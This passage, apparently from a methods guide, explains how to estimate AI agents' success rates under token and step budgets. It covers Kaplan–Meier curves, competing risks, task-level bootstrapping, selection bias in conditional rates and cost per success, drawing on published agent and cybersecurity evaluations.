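| Dropping cut-off replies | 60.1% | 65.3% |

Dropping the cut-off replies overstated the share by 11 and 16 percentage points, while the Kaplan–Meier estimates were off by about 1 and 2.5 points. Some of the remaining error may come from a link between the length of a conversation and the length of its last reply, which would make the censoring slightly informative.

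For agents, the useful comparison is between Kaplan–Meier and dropping the censored cases. Treating a cut-off reply as complete corresponds to counting an interrupted run as solved when it was interrupted, which no evaluator would do. Evaluators more often count interrupted runs as failures, which lowers the estimated chance of success instead of raising it.

### Simulating smaller budgets

An evaluator can use the same runs for every budget by running the agent with a large cap and then counting, for each smaller budget, the runs that had succeeded by that point.

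Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *International Joint Testing Exercise* with two models, which they call E and F. Their report covers the Cybench exercise mentioned earlier, run jointly by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries. The agents also attempted Intercode, a set of 79 mostly easier cybersecurity tasks. The baseline was ten runs per task with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and a further experiment used a cap of 5 million. Seah and colleagues then simulated limits from 10,000 to 5 million tokens. They counted a run as a success at a simulated limit if it had originally succeeded within that limit, and as a failure otherwise.

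This is sound up to 2.5 million tokens, because every run had at least the simulated budget. Beyond that, the simulated curve is biased downwards because it combines runs from both experiments. A run that stopped at its cap of 2.5 million counts as a failure at a simulated limit of 4 million, even though it might have succeeded with more tokens. If the runs were split equally between the two caps, the curve would show only half of any gain beyond 2.5 million. Kaplan–Meier would avoid this bias by removing the runs with the smaller cap from the set at risk once they reached it.

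The bias probably doesn't explain why the larger cap seemed to help so little, because Seah and colleagues also show the two experiments' success rates separately.

How often the agents reached the cap was a poor guide to whether they needed more tokens. On Cybench, model E reached it in about 81% of its failed attempts, compared with 19% for model F (the figure mentioned earlier), yet E's success rate barely rose with the larger cap. E often repeated a plan that had already failed, while F tended to call a tool for giving up long before it reached the cap. F was not run on Cybench with the larger cap, so the evidence that extra tokens helped little there comes from E.

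Both models gained little from tokens beyond the first million. Seah and colleagues recommend using a comparable model to find this point before an evaluation, then setting the token cap above it. The point will differ for other models and tasks. AISI, for example, found successes after 10 million tokens.

### Agents that know their budget

Simulating a smaller budget assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under that cap, but an agent that is told its budget may work differently.

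*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require web searches. With a limit of ten calls per tool, the agent answered 10.3% of the questions correctly when it had no information about the limit, and 12.8% when a tracker reported how many calls remained. With 100 calls per tool and no tracker, it answered 12.6% correctly. Truncating the uninformed agent's runs at ten calls per tool would therefore have underestimated the accuracy of an informed agent with that limit.

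The 2.5-point difference isn't large, given that the result for 100 calls varied by about 1.2 points between repeated runs. The tracker also advised the agent on how to use its calls, so knowing the limit may not explain all of the gain.

Training can make agents much more responsive to a budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained small models to complete requests in a simulated set of apps. The prompt stated how many steps the agent could take, and several of the training rewards penalised exceeding that number. Agents trained this way learned to fit more work into each step when steps were scarce, making around 1.9 calls to the apps per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32.

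Lamb and colleagues trained an agent on task success alone. It received the same budget information but made about one call per step whatever the budget, so its truncated runs are probably a fair substitute for runs with a smaller cap. But truncating the 32-step runs at step 10 for the agents trained with a budget would miss the extra calls they make when told they have only 10 steps.

These averages include only episodes that finished within budget, and episodes with many calls per step are more likely to finish when the budget is tight. This selection can't easily explain the whole pattern, though, because it also applied to the agent trained on success alone.

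Knowing that the budget is tight could also lower an agent's chance of success, for example if it submits a hasty answer. An evaluator can check for this effect by running a sample of tasks under the smaller cap, giving the agent the same budget information it would receive in use, and comparing the results with the truncated curve.

### Few runs at risk

The right-hand end of a Kaplan–Meier curve often depends on very few runs. Suppose that, in the ten-run example, two of the four runs that reached 10 million tokens had a cap of 20 million instead, and one of them succeeded at 15 million. Only two runs are at risk at that point, so this one success halves Ŝ from 0.533 to 0.267 and raises the estimated chance of success from 46.7% to 73.3%. Greenwood's formula gives a standard error of 21 percentage points, and the usual interval extends to 114%.

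If the other run then succeeded too, Ŝ would fall to zero. We would estimate that the agent always solves the task within its budget, even though only six of the ten runs did. Greenwood's formula would be undefined because its last term would have a zero denominator.

It therefore helps to print below the curve the number of runs still at risk at several budgets, and to end the curve where that number becomes too small to support an estimate. The evaluator should choose this cutoff before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to end the curve just after a lucky success. A long flat stretch at the end may mean that the agent has stopped making progress, or just that too few runs were left that could still have succeeded.

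### Runs that share tasks

Greenwood's formula treats runs as independent. In most evaluations, an agent makes several runs at each task, and these tend to end the same way because some tasks are easy for the agent and others are too hard. In Seah and colleagues' data, which has ten runs per Intercode task, all ten runs had the same outcome on 34 of the 79 tasks (43%) for model F and 40 (51%) for model E. If runs were independent and each had a 60% chance of success, this would happen on fewer than 1% of tasks.

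Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent can make the results look far too precise. In an extreme case, an agent attempts each of 40 tasks ten times, always solving half of the tasks and never solving the others. The pass rate is 50%, and counting all 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. But the repeated runs add no information, so there are only 40 observations, and the standard error is 7.9 points.

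A simple remedy is to resample tasks, which is a form of bootstrapping. The evaluator draws 40 tasks at random from the 40 in the evaluation, with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator includes all the runs for each drawn task, including the censored ones, computes the Kaplan–Meier curve, and repeats the procedure a thousand times or more. At each budget, the middle 95% of the resulting estimates form an approximate 95% interval.

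Resampling runs within each task measures only how much the result would change if the agent attempted the same tasks again. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) compute their intervals this way in *When Agents Slow Down*. They ran four agents on 14 open-ended problems, with five sessions per agent on each problem, and resampled whole sessions within each problem. Their intervals include the variation between sessions on those 14 problems, but not the uncertainty from having chosen those problems rather than others.

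For most evaluations, success on similar new tasks is the more interesting quantity, so the task is the natural unit to resample. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026), which predicts how models answer mathematics questions, follows the same principle by keeping all responses to a question together when dividing the data into training and evaluation sets. Where tasks come in families, even the task may be too small a unit. The 81 problems in DecompGym, for example, belong to nine families of nine. Resampling families would be more cautious, but nine is too few for a reliable interval.

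Extra runs at the same tasks reduce only the uncertainty from luck within tasks. With K tasks and m runs at each, the variance of the average success rate is roughly

B/K + W/(Km),

where B is the variance of the true success rate between tasks and W is the average variance between runs at the same task. Increasing m shrinks only W/(Km), whereas adding tasks shrinks both terms. If an evaluator can afford 400 runs and has enough suitable tasks, 200 tasks with two runs each will usually give a more precise estimate than 40 tasks with ten.

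## Handling wrong answers and early exits

The Kaplan–Meier estimator has no category for competing events, such as a wrong final answer or an agent giving up. If an evaluator codes these runs as censored, the estimated success rate will be too high, because the calculation treats a share of them as eventual successes.

Imagine ten runs with a cap of 10 million tokens. Three submit a correct answer, after 1, 3 and 6 million tokens. Three submit a wrong answer, after 2, 4 and 5 million. The other four reach the cap unfinished. The agent solved the task in 30% of its runs, but Kaplan–Meier with the wrong answers censored gives

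1 − (9/10) × (7/8) × (4/5) = 1 − 0.63 = 37%.

The extra seven points come from the three wrong runs. When one run submits a wrong answer at 2 million tokens, the estimator treats it as having the same chance of later success as the eight runs that continued, an estimated 30%. It gives the runs that were wrong at 4 and 5 million tokens a 20% chance each. These chances add 0.7 of a success that never happened to the three observed successes, and 3.7 out of 10 is 37%.

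### Cause-specific hazards and cumulative incidence

The solution is to model every way a run can end. Let T now be the token count at which a run ends by itself, whether in success or not, and let J be the kind of ending, with J = 1 for a correct answer and J = 2 for a wrong one. The **cause-specific hazard** of ending k is

h_k(t) = P(T = t, J = k | T ≥ t),

the probability that a run ends in way k at t, given that it was still going just before. If n_i runs are at risk at time t_i and d_ki of them end in way k, the estimate is d_ki/n_i.

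The **cumulative incidence** of ending k is the probability that a run has ended in that way by t:

F_k(t) = P(T ≤ t, J = k).

To end in way k at t_i, a run has to get past all earlier times without ending in any way, and then end in way k. Multiplying those two probabilities and adding up over time gives the **Aalen–Johansen estimator**:

F̂_k(t) = Σ Ŝ(t_{i−1}) × d_ki/n_i, over all t_i ≤ t.

Here Ŝ is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the probability that a run is still going, with every kind of ending counted as an event. Censoring wrong answers gives a wrong estimate because it replaces this Ŝ with a larger one that only correct answers reduce. *Tutorial in biostatistics* (Putter, Fiocco and Geskus, 2007) derives both versions and shows that the censored version is never lower.

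| Tokens (millions) | Runs at risk | Ŝ just before | Ending | Added to success | Added to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | correct | 0.1 | |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 | wrong | | 0.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8 | correct | 0.1 | |
| 4 | 7 | 0.7 | wrong | | 0.1 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.6 | wrong | | 0.1 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.5 | correct | 0.1 | |

The cumulative incidence at the cap is 30% for success and 30% for wrong answers, and the remaining 40% of runs are unfinished. Each run that ended adds one tenth to the incidence of its outcome, because there were ten runs and none was interrupted before the cap. As with Kaplan–Meier, the success estimate at a shared cap then equals the pass rate.

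The estimator becomes useful when something outside the agent cuts runs short. Suppose a server fault had stopped one of the four unfinished runs at 3.5 million tokens. Only six runs would then be at risk at 4 million, and the success at 6 million would add 0.467 × 1/4, or 0.117, to the estimated chance of success, bringing it to 31.7%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would give 30%, and dropping it would give 33.3%.

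Treating competing events as censored can produce impossible results. Putter and colleagues followed 329 men with HIV to see whether AIDS or a more dangerous form of the virus appeared first. With the other event censored, the Kaplan–Meier probabilities after 13 years were 56.7% and 49.6%. These add up to more than 100%, although only one event can come first. The Aalen–Johansen estimates were 40.8% and 37.5%.

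The error from censoring competing events grows with the number of those events. *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology* (Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, 2026) estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death in Danish patients who had had a blood clot in a vein. During the study, 48% of these patients died of something else. Censoring those deaths gave a risk of 30.7%, compared with 23.5% from the Aalen–Johansen estimator. In a comparison group where 30% died of something else, the figures were closer, at 23.2% and 20.2%.

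As a rule of thumb for drug trials, *Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends a competing-risks analysis when competing events are at least as common as the event of interest, or when they exceed 10%. In many agent evaluations, wrong answers alone would be common enough to meet this rule. The Aalen–Johansen estimate takes no extra data or effort to compute, so there is little reason to use it only when the rule is met.

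The same formula handles early exits. An evaluator can use a separate k for wrong answers, for refusals and for giving up, and the estimate for success stays the same however finely the failures are divided. Separating them is still useful because they call for different fixes. An agent that often gives up may need a different prompt, while one that often submits wrong answers may need a way to check its work.

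### What the 37% would mean

The 37% is how often the agent would succeed within 10 million tokens in a hypothetical setting where something prevented wrong submissions. A developer considering a checker that blocks wrong answers might well want to know this.

Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, argue that whether a competing event counts as censoring depends on which question the analyst asks. If the question is how often the agent succeeds under the actual rules, a wrong answer is not censoring, because we know that the run will never succeed. If the question is about a world without wrong submissions, it is censoring, because nobody saw what the run would have done in that world. Young and colleagues list three assumptions that the analyst then needs. Translated to agents, they are:

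- **Exchangeability.** This is the independent-censoring assumption, applied to wrong answers. The simple Kaplan–Meier calculation uses no history beyond the token count, so runs that submit a wrong answer must have had the same prospects as all the runs still going at that point.
- **Positivity.** Whatever a run's history so far, there is some chance that it carries on without a wrong submission. If a misleading task description traps every run that reads it a certain way, no remaining runs show what would have happened otherwise.
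- **Consistency.** "Preventing wrong submissions" has to mean something specific enough that the runs without a wrong answer show what would happen under it. Hiding the submit tool for a while, giving the agent a test suite and telling it that its answer is wrong are different interventions, and they would probably lead to different success rates.

Exchangeability is the most doubtful of these assumptions. An agent that submits a wrong answer may have misunderstood the task, in which case more time would help it less than it helps the other runs. But its solution may also have been correct except for one small bug, while the runs that continued were making no progress. So 37% could be too high or too low even as an estimate of the success rate if the wrong runs had continued. Without the assumption, the example only shows that this rate lies between 30%, if none of the three wrong runs would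 have recovered, and 60%, if all of them would have.

More runs of the same kind wouldn't settle whether the times of two competing events are dependent. Putter and colleagues explain that for any pattern of dependence between the times, there is a model with independent times that produces exactly the same cause-specific hazards, so the data can't distinguish between the two.

Medical researchers can't bring a patient back to see whether the cancer would have returned, but an evaluator can do the equivalent if the harness can save its state. The evaluator restores a run to the moment before the wrong submission, blocks the submission and lets the agent continue. Testing the planned intervention this way on even a modest sample of runs gives better evidence than the 37% figure.

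### When the agent may submit again

Whether a wrong answer is a competing event depends on the evaluation's rules. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, Inspect allows one attempt by default, but the evaluator can raise that number.

With three attempts, only the third wrong answer rules out success. Each earlier one is an **intermediate event**, which may change a run's prospects but doesn't end it. Putter and colleagues give the example of a leukaemia patient in a study of death, where a relapse changes the patient's risk from then on but doesn't end follow-up. They describe multi-state models, which estimate a separate hazard for each move between states. For an agent with two attempts, the states would be working with no rejections, working after one rejection, solved and failed. The hazard of success after a rejection then shows how well the agent uses its second attempt.

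Suppose the agent in the ten-run example may submit twice. The three runs with wrong answers continue: one succeeds at 7 million tokens, one submits a second wrong answer at 8 million, and one reaches the cap. The cumulative incidence of success is now 40%, and only one run has a competing event. This result doesn't test the 37% figure, because the agent learned from the rejection that its first answer was wrong, and it had no such information in the runs where it never submitted.

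If the agent has unlimited attempts and never gives up, every run ends in success or censoring. Wrong final answers are no longer a competing event, so the ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimator applies again. But with many attempts, success may no longer show much skill. If a question has four possible answers, an agent with four attempts can pass by trying them all.

Success rates from evaluations that allow different numbers of attempts therefore aren't comparable, even if the tasks and token budgets are the same. Allowing several attempts also assumes a scorer that tells the agent when it is wrong. Users of a coding agent often have a test suite that does this, but someone who asks an agent for a market analysis usually has no such scorer.

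Early exits also depend on the harness's rules. When an Inspect agent with a submit tool stops calling tools, the harness prompts it to continue. If the agent has no submit tool, the harness ends the run at that point by default, according to UK AISI's *inspect ai.agent*. Such an agent could end its run by accident if it pauses to write out a plan. An evaluator who sees many early exits should check for this before concluding that the agent gives up easily.

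AISI's Inspect usually marks both wrong answers and unfinished runs as incorrect, so an analyst who has only the scores would count the unfinished runs as wrong answers. The estimated share of wrong answers would then be too high. The estimated success rate at the cap would stay the same if every run had the same cap, but it would be wrong if the caps differed.

### A competing-risks model of answers to maths questions

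Jiang and colleagues built a full competing-risks model for language models. They used 2,787 questions from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics competition problems, and ten configurations of Qwen and Gemma models. Each configuration answered each question ten times with a cap of 4,096 tokens, which gave 278,700 responses. These are single written responses without tools or actions, so we can learn more from the study about the method than about agents.

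The analysis treated correct and wrong answers as the two competing events and censored responses that reached the cap, which made up only 3.4% of all responses. The table shows how responses ended for five of the configurations on the 1,387 questions the team kept for evaluation.

| Configuration | Correct | Wrong | Unfinished | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 578 |
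| Gemma4 E4B | 82.0% | 15.3% | 2.7% | 1,096 |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.3% | 11.7% | 0.9% | 730 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 1,229 |
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 595 |

Qwen3 14B and Qwen3.5 9B have almost the same pass rate but fail for different reasons. Qwen3 14B mostly gives wrong answers, so a larger token cap could add at most 0.9 percentage points to its pass rate. Qwen3.5 9B mostly runs out of tokens and could gain up to 9.7 points. The data don't show how much of that it would gain, and the statistical model that Jiang and colleagues fitted makes no predictions beyond 4,096 tokens.

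Simple counting is enough for this table. The model's purpose is to predict how responses to a new question will end, at any budget up to the cap. It treats time as continuous, so the hazards are rates, and the probability that a response is still unfinished at t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du).

A correct answer at t contributes h₁(t)S(t) to the likelihood, a wrong answer contributes h₂(t)S(t), and a response that reached the cap C contributes S(C). With t measured as a share of the cap, the hazard of ending k for configuration m on a question with features x is

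h_k(t) = exp(x·β_k + log t + α_km(t)).

The features x are ten numbers computed from the text of the question. The team used a separate model to turn each question into a list of 4,096 numbers (an embedding), then reduced the list to the ten combinations that best separated difficulty levels and subjects. The coefficients β_k differ between correct and wrong answers but are the same for all configurations. The last term, α_km, is a curve of straight segments that gives each configuration its own timing for each ending. A penalty on changes of slope keeps these curves simple.

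One feature learned from the difficulty labels shows why separate hazards for correct and wrong answers are useful. An increase of one standard deviation in this feature roughly halved the rate of correct answers but reduced the rate of wrong answers by only about 7%. Questions that score high on it therefore tend to end in a wrong answer more often, mainly because correct answers arrive more slowly and leave more time for wrong ones.

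The hazard of a correct answer rose early and then fell for all ten configurations. For five of them, including Gemma4 31B, the hazard of a wrong answer exceeded it in very long responses. On a typical question, a response from one of these five that finishes after the hazards cross is more likely to be wrong than right. Some correct answers still arrive after the crossing point, so it isn't necessarily the best place to stop.

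Jiang and colleagues measured fit by averaging the squared error of the predicted probabilities over all budgets, so lower is better. On the evaluation questions, the full model scored 0.0910. Removing the question features raised the error to 0.0973, making the hazards constant over time raised it to 0.0939, and doing both raised it to 0.0996. The full model's error was about 9% lower than the simplest model's, less than half the 21% reduction on the questions used for fitting. At the cap, the model predicted the average share of correct answers well but predicted too few wrong answers and too many unfinished ones.

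#### Choosing a model and a budget

The first application was routing, which means deciding which model should answer a question before any of them has tried. The router could choose from ten configurations and eight caps between 256 and 4,096 tokens. For each option with cap B, it calculated

F₁(B) − η × price per token × ∫₀ᴮ S(t) dt.

The integral is the expected number of tokens used, and η sets how much cost matters. The router picked the option with the highest value. The team tuned the router on part of the training data to minimise cost while losing at most one percentage point of correct answers compared with always using Gemma4 31B. The team also limited the increase in wrong and unfinished responses.

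| Method | Correct | Reduction in mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always Gemma4 31B, full cap | 97.30% | |
| Fixed mix of models, ignoring the question | 96.42% | 20.38% |
| Average of the 20 most similar training questions | 96.41% | 43.95% |
| Competing-risks model | 96.42% | 53.39% |

Most of the 53.39% saving doesn't depend on survival analysis, since averaging over similar questions, which involves no model of time, saved 44%. The best result came from a version of the model that used the whole embedding of each question, while the version with the ten features described above saved 45.19%. Most of the chosen options kept the full cap, so the router saved money mainly by choosing cheaper models rather than by stopping responses earlier.

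Jiang and colleagues used hypothetical prices, based on the number of parameters each model uses per token and multiplied by up to two for more capable models. On this scale, Gemma4 31B costs 62 units per token, while Qwen3.6 35B A3B costs 5.67 and still answered 94% of the training questions correctly. With those prices, almost any sensible router would save a lot. When the team gave all models the same base price, the saving shrank to between 6% and 12%, and the share of correct answers fell by more than the one point allowed.

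#### Predicting success over several attempts

The second application was to predict pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds. If every attempt had the same known chance p of success, this would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. Putting the model's predicted p into this formula greatly overestimated pass@k. With a budget of 512 tokens, the predicted pass@10 was 90.1%, but the true figure was 51.4%.

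The formula fails because questions with the same predicted p differ in difficulty. Suppose the model predicts 50% for two questions, but one always succeeds and the other never does. The formula gives 99.9% for ten attempts at each, while the correct average is 50%. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a beta distribution (a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1) to let the true chance vary around a corrected version of the prediction. They estimated the amount of variation from the training questions. The prediction at 512 tokens then became 52.1%.

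Across six budgets and one to ten attempts, the corrected predictions of average pass@k were off by an average of 0.9 percentage points. With the same correction, the version with constant hazards was off by 6.4 points. This gap is stronger evidence than the routing result for modelling time, although constant hazards are an easy baseline to beat. They imply that an unfinished response is equally likely to finish at any token, including the first few, but the shortest response in the data had 74 tokens. At the full cap, where timing matters least, the constant-hazard version was closer to the true pass@10 of 95.8%. It predicted 95.2%, while the other version predicted 93.9%.

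## Avoiding selection bias in conditional rates

Many published rates are conditional, which means they cover only some of an agent's runs. Examples are the accuracy of the runs that finished and the average cost of the runs that succeeded. These rates are easy to misread because the agent's behaviour helps determine which runs meet the condition. An evaluator who compares two agents on such a rate may be comparing them on different sets of tasks.

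### Accuracy among finished runs

In the ten-run example with competing events, three runs submitted a correct answer, three submitted a wrong one and four reached the cap. Accuracy among finished runs is 3/6, or 50%, but only 30% of the runs succeeded. If F₁(t) and F₂(t) are the cumulative incidences of correct and wrong answers, accuracy among the runs that have finished by t is

A(t) = F₁(t) / (F₁(t) + F₂(t)).

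The denominator is the share of runs that have finished, which is at most one, so A(t) is never lower than the success rate F₁(t). The more runs are unfinished, the larger the gap. Jiang and colleagues, who give this formula, point out that the set of responses it covers changes with the budget. The ten runs illustrate this:

| Budget (million tokens) | Finished runs | Accuracy among finished runs | Success rate, all runs |
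|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 67% | 20% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 6 to 10 | 6 | 50% | 30% |

Between 1 and 5 million tokens, accuracy falls from 100% to 40% while the number of solved runs doubles. Runs that finish early are often on easy tasks, so the same benchmark can show higher accuracy with a tight cap than with a generous one.

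Accuracy among finished runs is also an unreliable estimate of what accuracy would be if every run could finish. It is too high if the slow runs mostly end in wrong answers, and too low if they are mostly careful runs that eventually reach the right answer. Very long responses mostly ended in wrong answers for five of Jiang and colleagues' ten configurations.

A success rate calculated only over finished responses can hide a real difference between models. In Jiang and colleagues' data, Qwen3.5 9B had an overall success rate of 88.2% and Gemma4 31B one of 97.3%. Among finished responses, their rates were nearly equal, at 97.7% and 97.6%, because Qwen3.5 9B mostly failed by running out of tokens. Wiedmann and colleagues average only over runs that finished, which can hide differences in the same way.

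Median run times can have the same selection bias. *Harness or Model?* (2026) gave coding agents 1,200 seconds per attempt and compared native harnesses with a neutral one. One native harness reached the limit in only one attempt, while the neutral harness reached it in 32 of 160. The median times were 392 seconds for the native harness and 596 for the neutral one, but these include only completed runs, so the neutral harness's median excludes its slowest fifth. The median over all 160 attempts is roughly the time by which 80 of them had finished. That is about the 63rd percentile of the 128 completed runs, so the true gap between the harnesses is probably larger than 204 seconds. This median can be calculated without estimating how long the unfinished runs would have taken, because it only requires knowing that they took longer than the median.

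### Success after reaching a stage

Evaluators often split a long task into stages and ask how well an agent does once it reaches a given stage. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, each with two stages, such as finding a bug and then fixing it.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks: reached stage two | 50 | 50 |
| Easy tasks: finished | 45 | 40 |
| Hard tasks: reached stage two | 50 | 0 |
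| Hard tasks: finished | 10 | 0 |
| Finished, as a share of tasks that reached stage two | 55% | 80% |
| Finished, as a share of all tasks | 55% | 40% |

Agent B has the better stage-two rate but is worse on both easy and hard tasks. Its failures on hard tasks all happen before stage two, so the rate excludes them. Agent A reaches stage two on hard tasks, so its rate includes the failures that happen there.

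A real improvement can therefore lower the stage-two rate. If B's developers improved B so that it passed stage one on every hard task, and it then finished five of those tasks, its overall success rate would rise from 40% to 45%, but its stage-two rate would fall from 80% to 45%.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting both factors, 100% and 55% for A and 50% and 80% for B. Comparing the agents only on tasks where both reached stage two also works in this example, giving 90% for A and 80% for B. With real agents that comparison is less reliable, because passing stage one depends partly on luck and an agent may reach stage two after doing sloppy work in stage one. If the harness can restore a saved state, starting both agents from the same prepared stage-two state is better. This measures how well each agent does stage two, but not how well it handles the results of its own stage-one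 work.

A hazard is also a conditional rate, because it covers only the runs that are still unsolved at a given point. For the same 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, suppose that an agent's chance of solving any given unsolved task is the same in every million tokens.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per million tokens, easy task | 80% | 40% |
| Chance per million tokens, hard task | 10% | 8% |
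| Easy tasks still unsolved after 2 million | 2 | 18 |
| Hard tasks still unsolved after 2 million | 40.5 | 42.3 |
| Pooled hazard in the third million | 13.3% | 17.5% |

C is better than D at both kinds of task at every moment, but D has the higher pooled hazard late in the run. By then C has solved nearly all the easy tasks and has mostly hard ones left, while D is still solving easy ones. C's pooled hazard also drops from 45% in the first million tokens to 13% in the third, even though its hazard on each task stays constant. A pooled hazard that is low late in the run, or that falls during it, is therefore not enough to conclude that an agent becomes less effective in long runs.

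### Success by length of run

A related mistake is to plot success against run length. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta et al., 2026) introduces web-browsing agents of three sizes and tests them on live websites. At every size, the success rate falls as runs take more steps, and it falls more steeply on the harder benchmarks. The larger models also took fewer steps on average, and the paper suggests that efficiency is part of what distinguishes the better models.

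It is tempting to read the falling line as the effect of extra steps, but nobody assigned the runs their lengths. A run's length depends on how hard the task is, how many mistakes the agent makes and when it decides to stop. Let h₁(t) be the hazard of success at step t and h₂(t) the hazard of ending in any other way. A run has to be still going to end at step t at all, and that probability cancels, so the success rate among runs that end at step t is

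h₁(t) / (h₁(t) + h₂(t)).

The conditional success rate can fall because success becomes less likely, because failure becomes more likely, or because the tasks still open at step t are harder than those that finished earlier.

For example, suppose an agent takes 10 steps on every easy task and succeeds 90% of the time, and takes 30 steps on every hard task and succeeds 40% of the time. Success rate plotted against run length then falls from 90% to 40%. Stopping runs at 15 steps because longer runs succeed less often would reduce success on the hard tasks to zero. A step limit makes the decline look even worse, because every run that reaches the limit unfinished counts as a failure at the maximum length.

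The line can also slope the other way. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments, members of the public made 2,893 attempts. Successful attempts had a median length of 8.1 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.9 minutes, presumably because many people gave up early. This doesn't show that spending longer on the puzzles made people better at them. The slope depends largely on how failures end, because agents that quit when stuck have short failures, while agents that keep trying until the limit have long ones.

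The average number of steps per model is less prone to selection bias, since all the models attempted the same tasks. But if failed runs tend to be long, a model that fails less often will take fewer steps on average even if it is no quicker when it succeeds, so the average partly reflects the success rate. A plot of cumulative success against step budget, with one curve per model, would help. Every run stays in the denominator at every budget, so the curve never falls, and a quicker model's curve rises sooner.

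### What a success costs

Successful runs often cost little because the agent stops when it reaches the goal, while many failed runs use the whole budget. The average cost of successful runs can therefore be far below the cost of obtaining a success. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes dividing the cost of all runs by the number of successes instead, and gives figures for a frontier model on two of the company's cybersecurity challenges.

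| | Misused cryptographic scheme | Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.7% | 4.16% |
| Average cost of a successful run | $2.87 | $7.15 |
| Average cost of a run | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | $965 |

On the cryptographic challenge, the cost per success, counting failed runs, is 78 times the cost of a successful run. The ratio is 135 on the network challenge, where runs could last 1,000 iterations rather than 100, so failures were much more expensive.

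Irregular argues that a low success rate may be little comfort when attempts are cheap. An attacker who has many possible targets and can retry without consequences may be willing to pay $224. The figure matters less for a spy agency attacking one well-defended system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders. If a model never solves a challenge, Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before stopping, because failure after $10,000 is stronger evidence that the model can't solve it than failure after $2.

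An expected cost is an average, so spending $224 doesn't guarantee a success. It pays for about 59 runs, which have a 64% chance of including at least one success. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 175 runs, or roughly $670. Low success rates are also hard to measure. If a rate of 1.7% came from one success in 59 runs, the exact 95% interval for the rate would run from 0.04% to 9%. At $3.81 per run, that is between $42 and nearly $9,000 per success.

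#### Choosing when to restart

The cost per success depends on the cap, and a lower cap can make it cheaper. Let T again be the number of tokens a run needs to solve the task, and suppose the user stops every unsolved run at c tokens and starts a new one. Write R(c) for the expected total until the first success. One attempt uses min(T, c) tokens. With probability P(T > c) it fails, and the user is back where they started, facing the same expected total:

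R(c) = E[min(T, c)] + P(T > c) × R(c).

Solving for R(c) gives

R(c) = E[min(T, c)] / P(T ≤ c).

The numerator is the area under the survival function up to c, and the denominator is 1 − S(c), so a single Kaplan–Meier curve gives both if every run ends in success or censoring. If runs can also end in wrong answers, the numerator is instead the area under the probability that a run is still going, and the denominator is the cumulative incidence of success.

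Suppose an agent attempts one task ten times, with a cap of 10 million tokens per run. Four runs succeed, after 1, 1, 2 and 9 million tokens, and the other six reach the cap. The successful runs use 3.25 million tokens on average.

| Cap (million tokens) | Tokens used by the ten runs (millions) | Successes | Tokens per success (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 67 | 4 | 16.75 |
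| 10 | 73 | 4 | 18.25 |

At the full cap, the runs use 18.25 million tokens per success. Stopping each run at 2 million tokens lowers this to 6 million, even though fewer runs succeed. This is because the seven runs that continue past 2 million use another 55 million tokens and produce only one more success.

In general, raising the cap c lowers R(c), the number of tokens needed per success, only while the hazard at the cap is above 1/R(c), the successes per token that the user already gets by restarting. If the hazard is constant, R(c) is the same for every cap, so restarting neither helps nor hurts. Restarting helps when the hazard falls as a run goes on, for instance because some runs start with a bad plan and never recover.

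A cap of 1 million looks even better than 2 million in the table, but that result depends on two runs that succeeded just before reaching the cap. A slightly lower cap would have produced no successes. Picking the cap with the lowest estimated cost favours caps whose estimates are low by chance, so the user should test the chosen cap on new runs.

The formula also assumes that every restart has the same chance of success, which makes sense for one task but not for a mixture. Suppose the cap is 1 million tokens, and an agent always solves half of the tasks after 1 million tokens and never solves the others. The pooled estimate is 2 million tokens per success, but the agent needs only 1 million on each task it can solve, and no number of tokens is enough for the rest. Restarting also requires a scorer, as repeated submissions do.

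#### Penalties for failure

Some evaluators combine speed and success in one score, which then depends heavily on the size of the penalty for failure. *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, counts each failed attempt as twice the average time of the same robot policy's successful attempts. If s is the success rate and m is that average, the score is (2 − s) × m, and lower is better.

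This score is always less than twice a policy's average successful time, however often the policy fails. A policy that succeeds in 10% of attempts and takes 10 seconds when it does would score 19 seconds. A policy that always succeeds in 20 seconds would score 20 and look slightly worse. If the unreliable policy's failures also last 10 seconds, it needs 100 seconds per success on average. The study reports success rates next to the score, so a careful reader can notice such a case, but could not see it from a ranking by the score alone.

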